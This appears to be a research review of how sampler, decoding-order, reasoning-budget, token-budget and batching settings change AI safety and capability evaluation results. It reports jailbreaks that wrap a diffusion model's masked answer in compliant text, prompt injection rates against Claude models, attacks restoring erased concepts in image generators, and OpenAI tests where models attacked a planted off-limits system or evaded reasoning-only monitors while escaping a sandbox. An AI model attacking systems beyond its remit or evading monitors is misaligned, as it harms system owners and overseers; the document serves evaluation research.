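When a trained diffusion model produces bad text, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the network's predictions or the way the sampler uses them. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the network with exact probabilities, so any remaining error had to come from the sampler.

To do this, they needed a language whose true probabilities they knew. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a large collection of web text, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and built a Markov chain from the counts. In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it:

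$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \pi(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{T}P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of the first token and $P$ the probability of each token given the previous one. For any partly masked text from this chain, a standard algorithm gives the exact probability of each token at each masked position. It makes one pass from the left and one from the right, and combines them:

$$\gamma_i(v) = \frac{f_i(v)\,b_i(v)}{\sum_u f_i(u)\,b_i(u)}$$

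The forward term $f_i(v)$ is the joint probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and the visible tokens up to that position. The backward term $b_i(v)$ is the probability of the visible tokens after position $i$, given $v$.

Tang and colleagues gave these exact probabilities to four published samplers. Each sampler wrote 512 texts of 1,024 tokens at step counts from 8 to 1,024. The researchers then counted how often each token followed each other token and compared the results with the true frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger when two distributions differ more. Text drawn directly from the chain, token by token, scored 0.245 rather than zero because the frequencies in a finite amount of text differ slightly from the true ones even when sampling is perfect.

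| Steps | Tokens fixed per step | KL divergence, MDLM sampler (random order) | KL divergence, LLaDA sampler (confidence-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

With few steps, the MDLM sampler produced many token pairs that rarely or never occur in the true language, as in the "Sure, no" example. This error nearly disappeared when the sampler decoded one token per step. Two other samplers, SEDD and ReMDM, behaved almost the same way.

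The LLaDA sampler never came close to the right distribution, and its text became more repetitive as the number of steps increased. The share of three-token sequences that were distinct fell from 91% at 8 steps to 35% at 1,024, compared with almost 100% for text drawn directly from the chain. Drawing several tokens at once can't be the cause at 1,024 steps, because the sampler fixes only one token at a time at that setting.

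Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to this sampler's reliance on the network's confidence, which is more informative about language in a trained model than in their artificial one. The failure probably occurs because whether a candidate token is kept depends on its probability. Suppose a position should hold a common token 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. If the sampler always keeps the common token but redraws once when the rare one comes up, the rare token's share falls from 10% to 1%.

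In a safety test, this bias could raise or lower the compliance rate. If the model leans towards refusing a request, confidence-based remasking could make it comply less often than its probabilities imply. If it leans towards complying, the same rule could remove its occasional refusals.

This experiment separates the effects of the model and the settings more cleanly than any of the safety studies do, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. With safety labels alone, it's impossible to tell whether the model or the test changed. However, the experiment used an artificial language with no requests or refusals, so a KL divergence of 1.07 can't be converted into an attack success rate.

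### Decoding order

*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the safety of four open diffusion models (LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream) in six decoding orders. The orders were random, left to right, right to left, and three that start where the model's predictions are most certain, as measured by confidence, entropy or margin. The temperature was 0 throughout, and the default was 256 steps for 256 tokens, or one token per step. GPT-4o graded the answers to 50 requests from AdvBench and the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

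On plain requests, no model's harmful rate exceeded 3% when averaged over the decoding orders, and no order's rate exceeded 2% when averaged over the models. The gaps were larger when the researchers placed text around the masked answer. A diffusion model can use text that comes after its answer, so an attacker can add a closing sentence written as if the harmful answer were already there. The attacker can also supply a compliant opening. The table shows the harmful rates on JailbreakBench with the short closing text, averaged over the four models.

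| Decoding order | Plain request | Closing sentence added | Opening and closing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 43% | 68% |
| Left to right | 2% | 45% | 86% |
| Right to left | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| Entropy | 1% | 44% | 80% |
| Confidence | 1% | 40% | 78% |
| Margin | 1% | 41% | 79% |

The added text is part of the input, not an inference setting, but the differences within each column come from the decoding order. Right to left was the most harmful order with only a closing sentence and the least harmful with both additions. It was also the most harmful on AdvBench with a closing sentence, at 54% compared with 35% to 41% for the other orders. Mo and colleagues attribute this to right-to-left decoding starting next to the closing text, which therefore influences it more directly. The same reasoning would explain why left to right was the most harmful order when the attacker also supplied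 the opening.

No decoding order is safest in general. A low harmful rate can also reflect lower-quality text, which is how Mo and colleagues explain the random order's low rates. The choice of model mattered more than the order. With the short closing sentence, harmful rates on JailbreakBench ranged from 8% for LLaDA-MoE to 73% for LLaDA.

The plain-request results are weak evidence that decoding order has no effect, because the models refused nearly everything and left almost no room for a difference to appear. Harder requests that a model sometimes answers would be a better test.

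The privacy part of the same benchmark left more room for decoding order to change the results. Mo and colleagues gave the models 500 tasks in which they managed a database and received requests for private details. With no added text, the models leaked the details in 53.8% of cases when decoding in random order, 51.2% from left to right, and 42.0% when starting from the most confident positions. The researchers suggest that tokens expressing an intention to protect privacy tend to have high confidence, so a confidence-based order fixes them in place early. The models leaked least when decoding from right to left, at 23.0%, but again because the answers were poor.

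### Block size and output length

Mo and colleagues also varied the block size from 16 to 128 tokens and found only slight changes in rates of harmful output, with or without added text.

Output length had a much larger effect. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. An evaluator who tests a model at 256 tokens could miss most of the harmful answers that users would get at 1,024.

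The cause is less clear. Mo and colleagues suggest that longer answers give the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe text. The sampler may also have been fixing more tokens at once. If the step count stayed at the default of 256, the sampler had to fix four tokens per step instead of one to produce a 1,024-token answer, and the result would mix the effects of answer length and tokens per step.

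With added text around the answer, harmful rates peaked at 256 or 512 tokens and then fell. The researchers found that many of the longest answers were repetitive or meaningless, which further complicates the result. The same change in length therefore made the models look less safe on plain requests and safer under attack.

### Random or greedy remasking?

Li and colleagues compared remasking rules on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Their main experiments used 64 steps for 128 tokens, a single block and a temperature of 0.5. They also tried mixing the two rules by ranking each candidate with

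$$(1-\alpha)\,c_i + \alpha R_i$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in the candidate, $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. In one version $\alpha$ stayed constant, and in another it started at $\alpha_0$ and fell steadily to zero:

$$\alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the current step and $N$ is the total number of steps. The table gives the results for LLaDA. The WildJailbreak prompts here are disguised requests, PAD is an attack designed for diffusion models, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

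| Remasking rule | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, PAD | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.0% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Random | 20.7% | 88.7% | 63.9% |
| Mixed, constant $\alpha = 0.3$ | 21.0% | 89.8% | 67.6% |
| Mixed, $\alpha$ falling from 0.3 to 0 | 21.0% | 90.0% | 71.7% |

Random remasking lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak by 3.3 points and maths accuracy by almost 11 points. (The paper's introduction gives a larger effect on WildJailbreak, about 10.3%, which does not match these detailed results.) Against AutoDAN, an attack that automatically rewrites prompts, the ASR fell further, from 39.2% to 29.6%. Dream showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and its maths accuracy fell from 77.5% to 70.6%.

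Li and colleagues' explanation is that on a jailbreak prompt, refusal words and compliance words both get high probabilities at different positions. Greedy remasking keeps whichever has the higher probability, while random remasking sometimes keeps a refusal word with a slightly lower probability.

Worse text could also explain part of the drop. The grader's instructions count filler and irrelevant content as safe, so an incoherent answer can lower the ASR even if the model doesn't refuse. The grader seems reliable for ordinary greedy remasking, because it marked 24.0% of LLaDA's WildJailbreak answers as unsafe and human reviewers marked 22.5% of a sample of 200. The paper reports no human check for random remasking, where incoherent answers are more likely.

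Li and colleagues measure text quality by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model. Lower values usually count as better, but they can also reflect a lack of variety. When Tang and colleagues made the most probable choices even more probable, the perplexity of text in their artificial language fell from 688 to 1.27, and the text lost nearly all its variety. The lower perplexity of greedy remasking therefore doesn't prove that its text is better. The maths scores are stronger evidence that random remasking makes the output worse.

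TrustLDM didn't find random remasking consistently safer either. Random order had a lower harmful rate than confidence-based order when the attacker added text on both sides, but a slightly higher rate when the attacker added only a closing sentence. The two studies also used different temperatures, block sizes and numbers of tokens per step, so the results are hard to compare directly.

### Early steps matter most

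Since a kept token stays in the text, every later prediction depends on it. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on jailbreak prompts by forcing the first word of LLaDA's answer to be "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run. The earlier they inserted the word, the more the ASR fell, and they reported an advantage of about 22.6% for inserting it early rather than in the middle of the run.

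Part of this is unavoidable, because by step 32 the sampler has already filled in about half the answer and a single new word can't undo it. But the results for the mixed remasking rules support the same conclusion. Randomness that faded over the run gave the same ASR on WildJailbreak as constant randomness, and accuracy in maths was 4 points higher. So the later randomness seems to have damaged the text without making the model safer on those prompts.

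Safety training in left-to-right models can likewise act mostly on the first few tokens. In a diffusion model, however, the sampler may fix its first tokens anywhere in the answer. The decoding order and remasking rule determine which tokens are fixed first, so changing either could plausibly change a safety score even if the final text keeps the same length and format.

### Does the number of steps change safety?

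None of these studies reports a safety comparison in which only the step count changed. Mo and colleagues varied the decoding order, block size and length, and Li and colleagues varied the remasking rule. Tang and colleagues varied the step count but measured the text's faithfulness, not its safety.

Results on coding suggest the effect could be large. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while varying the step count, numerical precision and hardware. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points across step counts and 0.6 points across precision levels. On average, the model solved 15.4% of problems in the step-count runs and 31.1% in the precision runs, so some step counts must have greatly reduced its ability.

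The paper describes overall scores as very stable across settings, which is fair for changes in precision but not for changes in step count on coding tasks.

A setting that halves a model's coding score would probably change its safety score too, but the direction is hard to predict. With too few steps, a model might fail to write usable harmful instructions, which would lower the ASR. It might also fail to write a coherent refusal, which could raise the ASR if the grader looks for refusals. The two-token example shows both effects at once.

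A simple, direct test would be to keep the weights, prompts, output length and remasking rule the same, start with one token per step, and then reduce the number of steps. The prompts should include some that the model answers only part of the time, and each should be sampled several times. Incoherent answers should be counted separately, as Howard and colleagues did.

Until someone runs such a test, comparisons between diffusion models need care. Bertolani and colleagues point out that papers on these models use different step budgets and sampling settings, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from the model or from more favorable settings. They are discussing capability benchmarks, but the problem applies equally to safety evaluations.

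### Image generators

Most image generators also use diffusion, but they start from random noise instead of masks, and the network removes a little of the noise at each step. The scheduler, the counterpart of the sampler in a language model, determines how much to remove each time. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the image.

Safety research on these models often studies concept erasure, which changes a model to stop it from drawing something, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, using ten everyday concepts such as airplanes and cats. An automatic detector checked whether the erased concept still appeared. With ordinary text prompts, it found the concept in 96.1% of images from the original model and in 26.5%, 18.5% and 15.0%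 of images from the models modified with the three methods.

Every image used the DDIM scheduler, 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, so the results can't show whether an erased concept would return with 20 steps, a different scheduler or stronger guidance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, assessing 13 methods for removing nudity, violence and horror. They examined effectiveness, the need for training data, resistance to toxic prompts and damage to unrelated images, but their stated criteria did not include sampler settings.

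Two other results from Weng and colleagues suggest that the denoising process can matter a lot. In the first, the researchers replaced the starting noise, which the software normally draws at random. They ran the process backwards from a picture of the erased concept to find noise that would lead to it. With that noise and an empty prompt, all three edited models reproduced the concept more than 92% of the time. Choosing noise this way is an attack, and the noise is closer to a prompt than to an ordinary setting, but the result shows that the models could still draw what the erasure was supposed to remove.

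The second result comes from a defence that changes a single step and needs no retraining. Fairly early in the process, the software finds the part of the image where the concept is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. In the same attack, this lowered the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for one method, from 94.4% to 42.2% for another, and from 94.9% to 54.4% for the third. Such a targeted change is very different from choosing another scheduler, so it is little guide to how large an ordinary setting's effect would be. Repeating the text-prompt test with a second scheduler and a few other step counts would measure that effect, also without retraining.

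## How does the amount of reasoning a model is allowed change safety results?

Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic often reject or ignore a temperature setting, but users can still control how much the models reason. This reasoning budget, often set as an effort level, applies to each call. A separate token budget caps everything an agent reads and writes over a whole task, which can take hundreds of calls. For example, in the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task.

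The same effort level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reasons much more briefly at medium effort than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning can change average scores by more than temperature usually does. A model that reasons for longer can reach a different conclusion about what a request is for, or finish a task it would otherwise fail. At ordinary temperatures, individual labels changed but average refusal rates mostly stayed flat. In tests of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found only one significant effect of temperature, which was that higher values lowered one model's performance.

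### Does more reasoning make a model harder to misuse?

Early evidence suggested that models resist jailbreaks better when they reason more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested OpenAI's o-series, its first reasoning models, on 60 harmful requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, the researchers averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses, which approximates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. Robustness rose almost without interruption as the models used more compute. But the list of jailbreaks was fixed, so the result does not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

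More reasoning should help most when the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harmful meaning they had to piece together from the context. At the shortest context length, the safety ratio of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. The improvement was larger for requests that took more steps to piece together, which fits the idea that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

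There is much less evidence on whether extra reasoning makes models refuse harmless requests, which scores on harmful requests can't show.

More reasoning can also make models less safe. The smallest Qwen3 model that Latif and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers with reasoning switched on. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped small open models resist hidden instructions (prompt injection) and attempts to extract secret information, but made them less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning.

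One likely cause is that a longer text has more places for something harmful or secret to appear. Suppose each 100 tokens of reasoning had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing a secret. A model that reasoned for 1,000 tokens would reveal it 5% of the time, and one that reasoned for 10,000 tokens would reveal it 39% of the time. A grader who reads only the final answer would miss these leaks.

### Prompt injection with and without thinking

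Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares how often prompt injection attacks succeeded against two other models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, with and without thinking (Anthropic's name for reasoning before an answer). The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's extra prompt injection detectors.

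| Test | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons. Sonnet 5's rate rose against the older attacker, but this is weak evidence that thinking does harm, because the rise was from about 12 to 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over only a few scenarios.

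Opus 5's increase against the stronger attacker is larger but hard to interpret. When a safety filter detects cybersecurity content, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 results therefore come from a mixture of two models, and the mixture may differ with and without thinking, so the Sonnet 5 results are easier to interpret.

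Even for Sonnet 5, thinking helps much less against an attacker who can try many times. Against the stronger attacker, thinking halved the success rate per attempt, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without thinking.

Evaluators can also get the setting wrong without noticing. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models in earlier system cards had used thinking, because Anthropic's interface had started turning it on by default when a request did not mention it. The earlier comparisons were therefore between two versions of thinking and were of little use for learning how the models behave without it. Anthropic corrected the results in the new card.

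Some models can't run with thinking turned off, which complicates comparisons between models. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, Anthropic turns thinking off for the models that allow it. Mythos 5.1, with thinking on, correctly answered 89.9% of the questions that gave enough context, while Opus 5, with thinking off, correctly answered 82.1%. Some of that gap may come from the thinking rather than the model.

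### Effort, test awareness and monitoring

OpenAI reports several of its models' misbehaviour rates at maximum reasoning effort. In one test, evaluators gave the model very difficult hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable system nearby that it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Maximum effort is a sensible choice for a stress test, but a model may behave worse at other settings, and most users won't use maximum effort.

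Higher effort can also make a model more likely to mention that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level and 50.6% at the highest. Longer reasoning may make the model more suspicious, or may just give it more room to write down a suspicion it would have had anyway. Either way, good behaviour in those samples is weaker evidence of how the model acts in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

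Less reasoning can also make misbehaviour harder to detect, because many safety monitors look for signs of it in the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence monitors needed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to escape from a restricted environment without being noticed, lower reasoning effort made it more likely to evade monitors that saw only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions caught every successful escape in that test.

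### Why a capability score is a curve

Safety evaluators also measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network. These tests usually give an agent tools and let it work until it succeeds or runs out of budget, so a small budget can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular tested how larger token budgets affect models' success on their private hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, described in its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. When the context grew too long, software condensed the earlier work so that the agent could continue. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.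 Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, define the curve precisely. For attempt $i$, let $s_i$ be its final score and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The score at budget $t$, averaged over $N$ attempts, is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

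where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the agent reached its score within the budget and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can therefore run each attempt once at a large budget and calculate the score for every smaller one. If three attempts succeed after 1, 8 and 40 million tokens and a fourth fails, the score is 25% at 2 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. All three percentages describe the same model and the same four attempts.

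Success rates rise with the token budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

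Some benchmarks respond differently. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten attempts per task. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger budget they used.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
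| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets were already large and were less than doubled. HealthBench shows a plateau more clearly, because a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference to scores. On AISI's suite of hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

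The curves also depend on how answers are counted and what feedback the agents get. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers and counted the best one, so a curve could never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks, and models often replaced a good answer with a worse one on HealthBench. In the hacking tests, the agents were also told when they had succeeded, which is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked but less so for one who can't.

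Splitting a fixed token budget across several attempts can also raise the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Part of the increase comes from repeated sampling, because ten attempts give the model more chances to succeed at least once.

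Larger budgets don't always help in cybersecurity either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found almost no gain from a much larger budget for one model on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. The model may have used the extra tokens without making progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with budget, but that a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks. More tokens are useful when an agent can try something, see that it failed and try again, but less so when it is looking for the wrong evidence.

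### One model on both sides of a threshold

AISI summarises hacking ability as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For one recent model, the horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

If a developer required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above two hours, this model would need them when tested at 50 million tokens but not at 2.5 million, even with the same weights and tasks. If the horizon followed a straight line on logarithmic scales between those two measurements, it would cross two hours at about 16 million tokens. The developer could therefore decide the outcome, even unintentionally, by choosing the token budget.

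The token budget also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A low fixed budget can therefore understate how capable a new model is and how much it improves on earlier ones.

### Which budget should evaluators test?

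The case for a fixed, modest budget is that it keeps results comparable and testing affordable. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, considers a score at fixed spending sufficient for most purposes if scores level off early as spending rises. AISI itself has kept a 2.5-million-token cap when estimating time horizons. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but without it some models would succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. Testing at a default budget also shows what an ordinary user is likely to get.

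Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs are constraining outside safety evaluators, and that some have far less time to study models before release.

Evaluators have reason to test with the largest token budget they can afford, because a determined attacker won't stop at their default limit. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would cost about $3,550 per model. Harder tasks and longer runs would cost more, and a full safety evaluation includes many other tests.

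Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and rises again at large ones, where stuck agents waste tokens. AISI recommends looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget is a good guide to the cheapest way to attack, but it doesn't show the limit of a model's ability, since some tasks may be solved only with a larger one. An attacker who needs one particular success may be willing to pay more.

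Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that evaluators should project how a model would perform with far more compute than they can afford. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) notes that safety evaluations typically run on budgets under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. Brown also expects prices to fall, so a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes that developers' rules for handling dangerous models should account for realistic high-compute use.

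Nobody knows how far a trend in success rate will continue as the token budget grows. AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If 50 million tokens cost $10, then $10 million would pay for about 20 more doublings, and the same gain per doubling would predict a success rate of 137%. The curve must flatten before that, and data from small budgets may not show where. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, finds that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined, although the largest useful budget grew over time.

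Brown also points out that the only sure way to learn how an agent behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. These forecasts would be more convincing if evaluators first tested them on budgets they can run, for example by predicting the score at 50 million tokens from the first 5 million.

The right reasoning budget depends on what the evaluation will be used to decide. A fixed budget is reasonable for tracking models over time, provided that evaluators check whether newer models gain more from larger budgets. When testing for a danger threshold, a model that crosses it at any realistic budget has the capability, but if the model stays below the threshold while its score is still rising with the budget, the test has established only a lower bound. OpenAI describes its own capability results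 for GPT-6 Astra as lower bounds. A developer with such a result could test a larger budget or apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

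## Do serving optimisations that should change nothing change safety results?

Batching and speculative decoding are supposed to make a model faster and cheaper to run without changing its answers, whereas a larger reasoning budget is supposed to change them. Providers use both optimisations routinely, and outside evaluators usually can't tell whether they were on during a test. In practice, neither leaves the text exactly unchanged, so evaluators need to know how often these changes alter the safety labels.

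### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

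Computing a logit involves sums of thousands of numbers. The programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split each sum into parts, using whichever split is fastest for the current batch size. A request can therefore get slightly different logits when the server processes it with seven others than when the server processes it alone.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying results at temperature 0 mainly to changes in the number of other people's requests that arrive at the same moment, which a user can neither see nor control. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results every time, which counts against the common explanation that results vary because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

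The lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared 350 responses generated one at a time with versions generated in varying batches. Most pairs matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched for long again.

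The number format strongly affects how often this happens. Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits. Float32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more than either. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size, between 4, 8 and 16, for small open models under greedy decoding.

| Number format | Responses with a different first token | Responses with a different 20th token |
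|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | 0% | 0% |

Khatri's models continued film reviews, text messages and bare questions, which leave many plausible next words. When a model refuses a blunt harmful request, the likeliest candidates for each of its opening words are probably nearly tied less often.

Rounding has more chances to change the output when responses are longer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations in bfloat16, and zero in float32. For a similar-sized model that does not write long reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.7 points in bfloat16. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot.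 On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models.

### Making the output repeatable

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 of the model's answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, now offer these kernels as an option.

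Kernels that make output repeatable are slower because they can't choose the fastest way to split the work. In the lab's speed test, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown in SGLang, where a single request for repeatable output forced all 11 requests in a batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's speed by 56%. Their own system generates text with the ordinary kernels, then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a recomputed token differs, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the last match. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this extra check.

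*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes the same problem when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, can have another source of variation. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of sub-networks can depend on the other requests in the batch.

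A repeatable test helps identify what caused a change, but it isn't necessarily more representative of the answers users get. If they use a server whose batches vary, a repeatable test records only one of the answers they might get.

### Does batching change refusals?

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared safety labels for the same prompts at temperature 0 with batch sizes from 1 to 32. The study also included tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness as a control, because if batching only causes random changes in the text, capability labels should change too.

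In the first experiment, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of capability labels. In a smaller replication on a selected subset of prompts, 1.68% of safety labels and 0.42% of capability labels changed. These results suggest that refusals are especially sensitive to batching.

Most of the changes turned out to be scoring errors. The automatic scorer could give a refusal a different label just because its wording had changed. Kadadekar read 63 apparent changes and judged that 17 were real changes in the model's behaviour. This implies a corrected rate of about 0.16%, close to the original capability rate, so scoring errors may explain most of the gap between the safety and capability rates. The correction relies on one person's reading, so 0.16% is only a rough estimate.

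The gap also disappeared when Kadadekar tested 15 models, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The direction of the changes was inconsistent too. In the first experiment, 26 changes were towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones, a split that chance could easily produce. Across the 15 models, 81 changes were from refusal to compliance and 159 were the other way.

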